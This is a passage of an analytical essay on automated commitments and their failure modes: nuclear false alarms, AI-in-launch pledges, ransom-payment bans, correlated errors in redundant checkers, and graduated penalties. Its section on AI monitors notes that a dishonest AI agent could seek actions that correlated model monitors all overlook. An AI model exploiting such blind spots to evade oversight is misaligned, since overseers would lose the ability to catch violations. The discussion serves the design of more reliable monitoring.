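The argument from survival is harder to answer, but a state can ensure that it could retaliate after an attack without making retaliation automatic. The United Kingdom gets much the same assurance from submarines, whose commanders carry sealed "letters of last resort" with instructions in case the government has been destroyed. In the calculation above, a submarine that is sure to survive lowers *R* just as Perimeter did, but a person still decides whether the attack was real. A state without submarines, or one that fears an enemy could find them, has a stronger case for a system like Perimeter.

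A backup can also misfire. It is most likely to be switched on in a crisis, when a sensor error would be hardest to recognise. The people on duty may then be the best protection. Chatham House, a British research institute, studied past nuclear crises, including the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and found that duty officers matter as well as leaders, because whoever reads the data can calm a crisis or escalate it. But an officer's upbringing, beliefs and education affect that judgement, so two officers might read the same data differently, and human control can also fail.

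### Promises about AI and nuclear launch

Several governments have promised to keep AI from making nuclear launch decisions. On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom have a broader policy requiring human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions".

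The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded human control and oversight of the entire network of command, control and communications for nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that systems which include AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". States were to report on these policies voluntarily, and only as far as national security allowed.

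The differences in wording would matter for a system like Perimeter. If a crew had to press the button, the system would satisfy the Chinese and American promise, because a person made the decision to use the weapons. It would fit the French and British policy less well, because machines informed the decision by establishing that an attack had occurred and that the leadership was silent, and executed it by carrying the order to the silos. The General Assembly's wording raises a further objection, since Perimeter itself would have determined when a launch was considered and who decided on it.

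The same gap exists for AI. A program that gathers warning data and recommends a launch formally leaves the decision to the president. Yet if the president has five minutes and no other information, the recommendation may determine that decision. The Assembly listed this among its concerns, and mentioned flawed outputs and people's tendency to rely too much on machines.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). Six of the nine have nuclear weapons, and the other nuclear weapons states abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). Of the four governments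 whose promises the Assembly had quoted, three voted against its demand and China abstained.

These votes do not mean that the governments want machines to launch their missiles, because the resolution covered far more equipment than that used in the final launch decision and asked states to explain themselves in public. On the same day, the Assembly voted 167 to 5 for a milder resolution on military AI, which arranged informal exchanges of views in Geneva. France and the United Kingdom neither opposed it nor abstained.

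Resolutions of this kind do not legally bind states. The 2024 affirmation is not a treaty, so each government could abandon it without breaking one. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes resolution 80/23 as a cautious step, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear-armed and other states.

That divide remained at the end of 2026. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that in an October debate at the UN, the United States objected to any UN discussion of military "superintelligence". On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. According to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference.

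### What an unverifiable promise is worth

Outsiders have no good way to check that a nuclear-armed state keeps a promise to require a person's consent for a launch. Satellites can count silos, but that requirement depends on procedures and software, which states keep secret and can change without moving any missiles. Even a visit to the bunker would prove little, because an inspector could see an officer at a console without knowing whether that officer would question what appeared on the screen.

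The promise can still hold if each state has its own reasons to keep it. An accidental launch would invite retaliation, so even a government that never signed anything might insist on a human decision. Cheating in secret also brings only part of the benefit, because a state can't frighten an enemy with an automated threat without revealing the system and admitting that it broke its promise. A secret system can still make retaliation more certain and leaders at home calmer, and these benefits were enough for the Soviet Union.

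A state that cannot check whether its rival has an automatic system must assume that it might. One sensible response is to avoid actions that the rival's sensors could mistake for an attack, such as unannounced missile tests. A worse response is to build an automatic system of its own. Promises not to build these systems do little to prevent this if nobody can verify them, because a state that fears being the only one to comply cannot confirm that others are complying too.

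### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. Many have nothing to do with commitment, but some could carry out a threat. For example, a state might announce that armed drones will attack any vehicle that crosses a line, and leave them to enforce this. Speed is a better argument for automation here than in nuclear launch, because a defence against incoming missiles may have to fire before a person could assess the data. However, a system of this kind mistakenly shot down a British plane in Iraq in 2003.

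Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its members met in Geneva in November 2026 for a five-day review conference. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon.

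The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and any one of them could have blocked it because decisions under the convention require consensus. After talks that ran past four in the morning on 21 November, the parties agreed on a compromise, which The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) describes as watered down. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

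Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity. The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

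Support outside the convention is wide and has lasted. In 2023, a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In October 2026, 163 states voted for another, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The first resolution asked only for governments' views and a report, but the second called for negotiations. Neither resolution binds the countries that build most of the weapons.

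A treaty would also need a way to tell which weapons break it. A drone that a pilot steers by radio and one that chooses its own targets can look identical, and a software update may turn the first into the second. Wreckage may show what was hit but not whether a person or the weapon chose it. Limits on where such weapons operate, how long they stay active and what they may attack would be easier to monitor, because violations would leave visible effects. These limits would also reduce the damage from a misfire, whether or not a person had been watching.

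### Why a ban on automated extortion is hard to enforce

A ban on automated threats to extort money would give extortionists little reason to stop, because they are already breaking the law. They also hide, often in another country, whereas the few states that could automate nuclear retaliation are well known.

The tool is also hard to outlaw, because honest traders use programs that work much the same way, such as one that releases a purchased file when payment arrives. The victim is the only outsider who needs to see the threat, and may prefer to keep quiet about it.

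Lawmakers therefore try to make extortion unprofitable by banning ransom payments. Such a ban is a commitment that the state makes on the victim's behalf, much like the bet that stops Schelling's buyer from offering more than $16,000. An extortionist has no reason to threaten a victim who he knows cannot pay, so the ban works best when it is in place and known to him before the attack. Once an attack has begun, each victim may be better off paying, even though every payment finances attacks on others.

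Most of these bans cover public bodies. Covington's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) lists North Carolina and Florida among the US states that forbid public entities to pay ransoms. The British government already forbids its own departments to pay and plans to extend the ban to the whole public sector and to operators of critical infrastructure. The wider ban was still a plan in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Governments Weigh Ransomware Payment Bans as Hackers Grow Bolder* (2026).

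Australia requires disclosure instead. According to the email-security company Paubox, organisations there with an annual turnover above 3 million Australian dollars may still pay a ransom but must report the payment within 72 hours. In the United States, sanctions work as a partial ban, because some ransom payments need a Treasury licence and the Treasury reviews those applications with a presumption of denial.

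### Whether refusing to pay reduces attacks

The case for banning ransom payments rests more on reasoning about incentives than on measured results. The security firm Emsisoft has argued that governments should cut off gangs' income because gangs use it to expand. Based on the available figures, the share of victims who pay would probably have to fall a long way before attackers gave up.

Suppose attacking a company costs a gang $2,000, and a victim who pays hands over $60,000. The gang breaks even if one victim in thirty pays. If the share of victims who pay fell from 60% to 30%, the gang's income would halve but still be nine times its costs. Software that makes attacks cheaper would lower the break-even point.

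Something like this seems to have happened. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports figures from Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions. The share of victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. Yet in 2025 claimed attacks rose by 50%, the median payment rose by 368% to nearly $60,000, and the total paid barely changed. Gangs have reasons to claim more attacks than they carried out, which would make the share of victims who paid look lower than it was.

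US bank reports also show that the number of payers is a poor guide to profits. Reported ransom payments rose by 77% in 2023, to $1.1 billion, although Chainalysis figures show that the share of victims paying fell that year. The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) notes that payments dropped in 2024 and suggests that law enforcement may deserve some credit. The bank reports cover only cases that reached the authorities.

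These figures don't isolate the effect of a ban. Payments declined while most private companies could still pay, and better backups, police action or distrust of criminals could each explain part of the decline. A fairer test would compare attacks on public bodies in North Carolina and Florida, before and after their bans, with attacks in similar states that allowed payment. It would also have to count attacks on private firms, because a ban could send gangs to other victims without making extortion unprofitable.

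### The objection that bans hurt victims

The main objection to a ban on ransom payments is that it punishes people who are already in trouble. The Ransomware Task Force, a group convened by the Institute for Security and Technology, opposed a US ban for this reason. IBM's *Should there be a total ban on ransomware payments?* reports the group's view that an immediate ban would worsen the harm to victims, society and the economy. The group argued that most organisations were not ready to withstand an attack, that a long interruption could close a small business, and that health care, education and government were especially exposed. It left open the possibility of a later ban and set milestones to reach first.

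The size of the penalty needed to deter payment adds to this problem. Suppose a hospital would lose $2 million if it refused to pay a $200,000 ransom. A fine will deter it from paying only if the expected fine exceeds $1.8 million. If the authorities discover three in ten secret payments, the fine must exceed $6 million, three times the damage the attack would have done. ITPro's *A ransomware payments ban risks criminalizing victims* reports a warning from Dominic Trott of Orange Cyberdefense that a blanket ban could "shift the focus of criminality" from attackers to victims.

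Exemptions reduce the harm but weaken the commitment. If hospitals may pay when lives are at risk, a gang has a reason to attack hospitals and to make sure lives are at risk. Public money for recovery would avoid this problem. If the state covered most of a hospital's loss, the hospital could afford to refuse, and a much smaller fine would be enough to deter payment. The money would have to come with conditions, or organisations might spend less on their own defences.

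Compliance with a ban on ransom payments is easier to observe than compliance with rules on nuclear weapons, but observation is still far from perfect. Many ransoms are paid in cryptocurrencies whose transactions are public, but the records do not name the payer, and an intermediary can pay on the victim's behalf. Reporting duties can supply some of the missing information. The US cybersecurity agency has planned a rule that would require operators in 16 critical sectors to report ransom payments within 24 hours. However, a company that has broken a ban will be reluctant to report it, so a strict ban may produce less information than a milder rule.

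Ransomware attacks are also shifting from locking victims' files to stealing them, according to ITPro's *Companies are still paying ransoms to cyber criminals despite official advice*. Victims who pay to keep stolen data private cannot tell whether the thief kept a copy, whereas they could test a key to locked files. That uncertainty gives them a good reason not to pay, which protects them without any law. The uncertainty would disappear if criminals could reliably prove that they had deleted the data.

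A ban on paying ransoms does not protect victims from an attacker who never checks whether they can pay. A program that spreads by itself may lock the files of a public hospital in Florida as readily as those of a private company elsewhere. The ban can discourage people from releasing such a program if enough of its likely victims are unable to pay. Once the program is running, the ban can no longer prevent attacks, and victims depend on backups and outside help.

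## Confirming a violation before enforcement starts

The designer of an automatic commitment can require several sensors, data sources or human approvers to examine the same event, and let enforcement start only if enough of them agree that a violation occurred. This redundancy works well as long as the checkers make mistakes at different times, but both machines and people make mistakes together more often than designers tend to assume.

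### The two-of-three rule

Suppose three sensors watch for a violation, and each raises a false alarm on 1% of the occasions when nothing has happened. If the system waits for at least two alarms, it misfires when exactly two sensors err or when all three do. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. A single sensor would misfire more than thirty times as often. For any system that needs *k* alarms from *n* sensors, each with an error rate of *p*, the chance of a misfire is the sum, from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*, of

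C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* sensors out of *n*.

These sums assume independent errors, meaning that one sensor's false alarm makes another's no more likely. Suppose instead that one in ten of each sensor's false alarms has a cause that sets off all three, such as a bad software update. These shared false alarms alone produce a misfire 0.1% of the time. Chance overlaps among the remaining errors add roughly 0.02%, so the total is about 0.12%, four times the earlier figure. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several supposedly independent checks fail together.

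A stricter rule also misses more real violations. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each sensor misses 5% of them, independently of the others.

| Alarms needed | Misfires, independent errors | Misfires, one error in ten shared | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 3.0% | 2.8% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 14% |

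When some errors have a shared cause, requiring all three sensors to agree instead of two hardly reduces misfires, but it makes the system miss about twenty times as many violations. In the earlier example of a violation that brings in 30, a penalty of 100 would still deter under unanimity. A penalty of 35 would fall to an expected 30, so the violator would lose almost nothing on average. Someone who can jam a sensor could avoid the penalty altogether, because under unanimity a single silent sensor blocks enforcement.

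The two-person rule is a unanimity rule under which two people must both approve an action and neither can carry it out alone. It protects well against one person who panics or acts maliciously, but much less well against a false report that both read on the same screen.

### The missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, American commanders received a false warning of a Soviet attack. Staff at the North American air defence command, NORAD, were testing computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) recounts that the attack appeared at the same time on screens at the bomber and missile headquarters and at the Pentagon's command centre. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that this made a local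 glitch seem unlikely. But a memo to the president, which the National Security Archive has published, states that the system had automatically passed the warning on to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, as its designers intended. The centres seemed to confirm one another, but they were all looking at the output of one computer.

The screens showed 1,400 missiles, and NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that the alarm was false, according to the National Security Archive. Other warning systems had reported no launches, which revealed the error. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. A president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, although the checking could begin before anyone woke him.

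Robert Gates, a later director of the CIA, recalled that the news nearly reached President Carter. An aide, William Odom, telephoned the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from ringing the president when Odom called a third time to say that the other systems showed nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980. The later date is plausible because Odom wrote about listening in on a warning conference that night.

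According to the Pentagon, the fault in June 1980 was a failing 46-cent chip that changed some of the zeros in NORAD's messages to twos. The computers regularly sent out messages reporting "000" missiles launched, and the bomber headquarters instead read that 2 and then 200 submarine missiles were on their way. Submarine launches off the American coast could leave as little as three to seven minutes of warning. Bomber crews started their engines, but the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off further action. NORAD kept its computers running to find the fault, and on 6 June the same error appeared and the crews responded again.

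In September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system falsely reported American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the warning because it showed only a handful of missiles, when he had learned to expect hundreds, and because no radar had confirmed it. He told his superiors it was false. Specialists disagree about how close this came to war. Some think leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Others point out that at least three levels of command were above Petrov's, and that Soviet plans called for waiting for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before retaliating.

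Each time, the evidence against the alarm came from equipment that did not share the fault. A two-of-three rule would have prevented a launch in 1979 if it had counted satellites and radars, but not if it had counted command centres. Designers should therefore compare the original readings before any computer combines them, and count two displays fed by the same computer as one source.

Independent sensors can still be wrong at the same time by chance. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook a space object for a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive, and officers held an emergency conference to assess the threat. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if relations had been tense enough to make officers nervous.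 A real test launch might have seemed to confirm a false alarm.

In these cases, the lack of a signal from a sensor also counted as a "no" vote, but it is evidence that no violation occurred only if someone knows that the sensor is working. Perimeter, by contrast, treated a dead link to Moscow as a sign that the leadership might be gone.

### Independent programs with the same faults

Software designers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

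Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, a trigger like the ones in this section. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed, and in two of those cases eight did. If the errors had been independent, about 127 such cases would be expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

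Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, and that testing may catch individual slips but leave common misunderstandings behind. If so, the errors that remain in a well-tested system are the ones its checkers are most likely to share.

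Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had described it inaccurately. A recent repetition, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, supports the original result. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to five AI coding systems, which used 23 language models between them and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115.

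Two-of-three voting still cut the average number of failures in a million cases from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. Most of this gain came from outvoting a very poor program. The worst program failed 10,469 times on its own, while the worst trio failed 419 times. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. When two members of a trio shared that mistake, voting could not correct it.

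It is hard to prove that programs fail independently enough for the most dangerous uses. Suppose two programs each fail once in 10,000 cases. If they are independent, they should fail together about once in 100 million cases, and confirming this would take hundreds of millions of realistic tests. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

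### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies tend to err together, so they are less independent as checkers than they may appear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

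Some of this agreement reflects faulty questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it compared got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, partly because the test itself was flawed. When the answer key is wrong, models that agree on the correct answer are counted as making the same mistake.

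Kim and colleagues tested older models, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. The three were right about 92% of the time on one standard set, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors.

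A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of judges. With *n* judges and an average correlation of *ρ*, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

It is about 1.4 for these three models. This figure measures how much separate information the panel provides, and does not predict how often its majority will be right.

Larger panels gain little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. By the same formula, the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one in a thousand. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, and the panel did no better than its best member. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed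 from the majority view of 100 people, and many of the items had divided those people, so some of the "errors" are matters of interpretation. Smarter ways of counting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

### What this means for AI monitors

The three-sensor calculation shows what these correlations would do to a panel of AI monitors. Suppose each of three monitors wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. The chance that a given pair err together is then

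0.01² + 0.56 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0056,

or 0.56%, instead of 0.01% under independence. A two-of-three rule would misfire at least that often, which is about nineteen times the 0.03% in the table. It would still be an improvement on a single monitor, but by less than half. The correlation comes from a task of comparing written answers, and nobody knows whether it would be the same for judging violations of an agreement.

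Missed violations raise the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. If a monitor and the agent it watches both misread a rule in the same way, the monitor will approve the violation. A dishonest agent could also look for actions that one model overlooks, and there is a fair chance that other models will overlook them too.

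Mixing models of different strength makes the judges more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were much less accurate, and the mixed panel did slightly worse than the three leading models alone on one set of questions and slightly better on another. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of cases with trusted answers to measure which errors the judges share before choosing the voting rule.

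Checking another kind of evidence may make a greater difference. If an agreement limits the size of AI training runs, for example, one monitor could read the company's records while a meter measures the building's electricity use. A misleading document might fool several language models at once, but it would not affect the meter. However, the meter's readings would not distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted use of the same chips.

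### Prices that a contract cannot check

Many smart contracts act on a market price, which they get from an outside service called a price feed. Suppose a lending contract sells a borrower's collateral if the collateral's price drops below 80. The true price is 100, but the feed reports 10. The contract follows its code and sells the collateral, so the borrower loses it even though the loan was sound.

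Sun and colleagues point out that a commitment can be credible even when its inputs are wrong. Cryptography can show that nobody has altered the contract or the message, but not that the price in the message is right. People who stand to gain from a false input may also supply one deliberately.

A common remedy is to use the median, or middle value, of several feeds. If three feeds report 100, 99 and 10, the contract uses 99 and does not seize the collateral. The median of three feeds works like a two-of-three rule for numbers, because one false price cannot push the result outside the range of the two accurate ones. This protection disappears if two of the feeds take their prices from the same small exchange, where one large trade could move both.

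The contract can also require each price supplier to leave a deposit that it loses if it reports falsely. The deposit has to exceed what the supplier could gain by lying. Sun and colleagues warn that monitoring and punishment are not enough when rare events carry very large payoffs, and they mention a $20 million loss from exploiting unequal payoffs in commitments.

### How extra checks can make things worse

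Redundancy can also lower reliability, because every added component can break. Knight and Leveson note this even for hardware, where redundancy has a much longer record. In June 1980 the sensors were working, but a computer that passed on information about launches produced the false warning. The extra equipment for comparing several sources therefore needs checking too.

Sagan criticises the organisation that runs the equipment as well as the equipment itself. The National Security Archive summarises his view that the alarms were "normal accidents", which complex systems produce from time to time, and that officials were too ready to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape. NORAD's difficulty in finding the causes supports his view. It could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests, and its commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure of 1979. Harold Brown, the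 defence secretary, told Carter to expect another false alert from some unrelated fault, but was confident that the people reading the data would prevent anything irreversible.

That confidence is harder to justify if each checker relies on the others. Suppose one officer, working alone, catches 90% of false alarms. Two such officers working independently would catch 99%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 60%, together they catch 84%, fewer than one officer working alone. The pair does better only if each still catches more than about 68%. Frequent false alarms may also make checkers less careful. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

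Designers can reduce this reliance by having each checker record a verdict before seeing anyone else's, and by making each one responsible for a separate part of the evidence so that nobody can assume a colleague has covered it. Hardware engineers go further and look for any single cause that could make every copy fail, such as the vibration that once disabled all three copies of an aircraft system and caused a crash. They then change the design to remove that cause or make it less likely.

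What a system does when its checkers disagree also matters. Knight and Leveson describe the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs run on different processors. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay, and the crew can land safely by other means. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control its signals in the Gothenburg area, and any disagreement turned the lights red.

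The equivalent for a commitment is to withhold the penalty until someone has found out why the checkers disagree. This delay suits a fine or the seizure of a deposit, which will hurt just as much a week later. It works less well if the violator can prolong the disagreement, for instance by tampering with one sensor, or if a response is needed within minutes. A train can wait at a red light, but a missile defence that does not fire while its sensors disagree may let a real missile through.

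## Slower, smaller and graduated penalties

No set of checks catches every false alarm, so designers also need to limit the damage from those that get through. They can make the penalty smaller, apply it in steps, or delay the irreversible part until someone has had time to look for a mistake. Each of these also helps real violators, who may escape during the delay or decide that a smaller penalty is worth accepting.

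### When waiting pays

Suppose an alarm has gone off, and there is a chance *φ* that it is false. Enforcing a false alarm would cause a loss of *L*. If investigators find errors at a rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that they find this one within *T* hours is 1 − e^(−*λT*). If the alarm is true, each hour of delay costs *c*. Waiting *T* hours is better than acting at once when

*φL*(1 − e^(−*λT*)) > (1 − *φ*)*cT*.

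If an alarm has a one-in-five chance of being false (*φ* = 0.2), the misfire loss is 100 and errors are found at a rate of 0.5 per hour, a four-hour wait has an expected benefit of about 17. If each hour of delay causes a loss of 2, the expected loss from waiting is 6.4 and the wait is worthwhile. If each hour causes a loss of 10, the expected loss is 32, and acting at once is better than waiting four hours.

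A shorter wait may still pay. The benefit of waiting grows more slowly as time passes, because the investigators have probably found the error already if there was one, while the cost keeps rising at the same rate. The best wait is the one at which another minute would cost as much as it saves:

*T* = (1/*λ*) × ln(*φLλ* / ((1 − *φ*)*c*)).

| Hourly cost of delay (*c*) | Net gain from waiting four hours | Best wait | Net gain from the best wait |
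|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.9 | 3 hours 40 minutes | 10.9 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1 hour 50 minutes | 4.7 |
| 10 | −14.7 | 27 minutes | 0.4 |
| 12.5 | −22.7 | None | 0 |

A wait is useful only if somebody uses it to investigate; otherwise *λ* is zero. When delay costs 10 an hour, doubling the speed of the investigation raises the gain from the best wait from 0.4 to 4.7. The formula also assumes that investigators can find every error eventually. If they share the misunderstanding that caused the alarm, as the student programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment often did, more time won't help them.

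Violators can use the wait too, for example to move their money out of reach, and each escape weakens deterrence just as a cancelled penalty would. A designer can reduce this problem by having the device freeze a deposit at once, with no transfer until the wait is over. A guilty party then cannot hide the deposit, and an innocent one loses the use of it for a few hours after a false alarm. Missile launches have no equivalent of a freeze, which is one reason waiting is so much harder there.

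A fixed wait that applies to every change in the system can also delay urgent repairs, as time locks on smart contracts have done.

### Caps and steps

A cap can limit the size of a single penalty or the total that a device may impose before a person reviews its actions. Limits on the total matter because software can repeat errors quickly. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour because of a faulty program.

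Suppose 50 companies have signed an agreement, and a bad update makes the enforcement program fine each of them 100, for a total loss of 5,000. If the program can impose only three fines a day without human confirmation, the loss on the first day is 300. Such a cap should postpone the remaining fines rather than cancel them, or companies could avoid punishment by all breaking the agreement on the same day.

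Graduated penalties start small and grow with repeated alarms. They suit parties who deal with each other often, because a single error does little harm and a persistent violator still pays heavily. But if a violation brings in 30 and the first fine is 10, every party can break the agreement once at a profit of 20, even if later fines are 100. Raising the first fine to 35 removes the profit. If one violation could cause a catastrophe, a mild first penalty is a mistake, because there may be no second violation to punish.

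Requiring a second alarm before the heavy penalty also filters out temporary errors. This safeguard fails if a sensor stays broken, because the sensor will raise a second false alarm.

### Punishment when records contain errors

Experiments with people give some idea of how lenient to be. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), 384 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for money. In each round a player could pay 2 units to give their partner 3 to 8 units, depending on the session. After each round the pair had a seven-in-eight chance of playing again. In most sessions the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players learned when it had reversed their own move but not their partner's, so an apparent betrayal might have been an accident.

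People punished more slowly when accidents were possible. In sessions with a benefit of 8, players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 42% of the time when there were no errors, 77% when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, and 66% when it reversed one in eight. Many players wrote afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was a mistake.

Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies people were using and simulated what each would earn against that mix of opponents. The table gives expected earnings per game for four of these strategies when the benefit is 8 and one move in eight is reversed.

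| Strategy | Overlooks a first defection | Can return to cooperation | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop cooperating forever after one defection | No | No | 24.0 |
| Answer each defection with one defection | No | Yes | 29.0 |
| Stop forever after three bad rounds in a row | Yes | No | 29.2 |
| Defect only after two defections in a row | Yes | Yes | 29.7 |

Overlooking a first offence recovered most of what the harshest strategy lost. So did forgiving an offence after punishing it, and doing both added little. A commitment device that imposes a permanent penalty after a single report resembles the harshest strategy, so these results suggest that its designer could improve it a good deal by either requiring more than one report or making the penalty temporary.

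When the benefit of cooperation was only 3, the best strategy in use was never to cooperate. Lenient players could also be exploited. Someone who defected in the first round and then punished only double defections would have earned slightly more than anyone did, although the analysis found nobody using this strategy at that level of benefit. An AI agent that searches more thoroughly for profitable strategies might find it. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a page in an atlas of replications, reports that a later team successfully replicated the study.

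Players in that experiment could punish only by withholding cooperation. Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, let people pay to fine one another, which is closer to what an enforcement device does. They put 339 students in groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and either kept them or gave them all to the group. Every contribution gave the three members 10 tokens each, so keeping the tokens left a student 10 better off but made the group poorer. In half the treatments, one contribution in ten appeared on the public record as a refusal to contribute.

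Some groups could not punish. Others could use a regular punishment, in which a member spent one point to take three from another, up to the target's earnings from that round's contributions. A third set could use a severe punishment, which took six points for each point spent and had no cap for the round.

| Average earnings per round | No punishment | Regular punishment | Severe punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
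| Accurate records | 22.8 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| One contribution in ten misrecorded | 22.0 | 19.1 | 23.5 |

Groups with harsher punishment earned more when records were accurate. When records contained errors, groups with the regular punishment earned the least, though it is uncertain whether they did worse than groups that could not punish. The difference was statistically significant in a regression but not in a simpler comparison of group averages (*p* = 0.319). Groups with the severe punishment earned about as much as groups with none, because the gains from extra cooperation roughly offset the damage from fines.

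These figures suggest that a smaller penalty is not always safer. When the records contained errors, students recorded as non-contributors lost an average of about 7 points under the regular punishment and about 10 under the severe one. Keeping the tokens was worth 10 points. The regular fines were too small to make most students contribute, so students kept breaking the norm and fining one another, including some who had contributed. Ambrus and Greiner also found that contributors who were fined were less likely to contribute in the next round. The severe punishment was stronger than the regular one and also had no cap, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. But the results fit the deterrence condition, under which a designer can safely shrink a penalty only while it remains larger than the gain from a violation.

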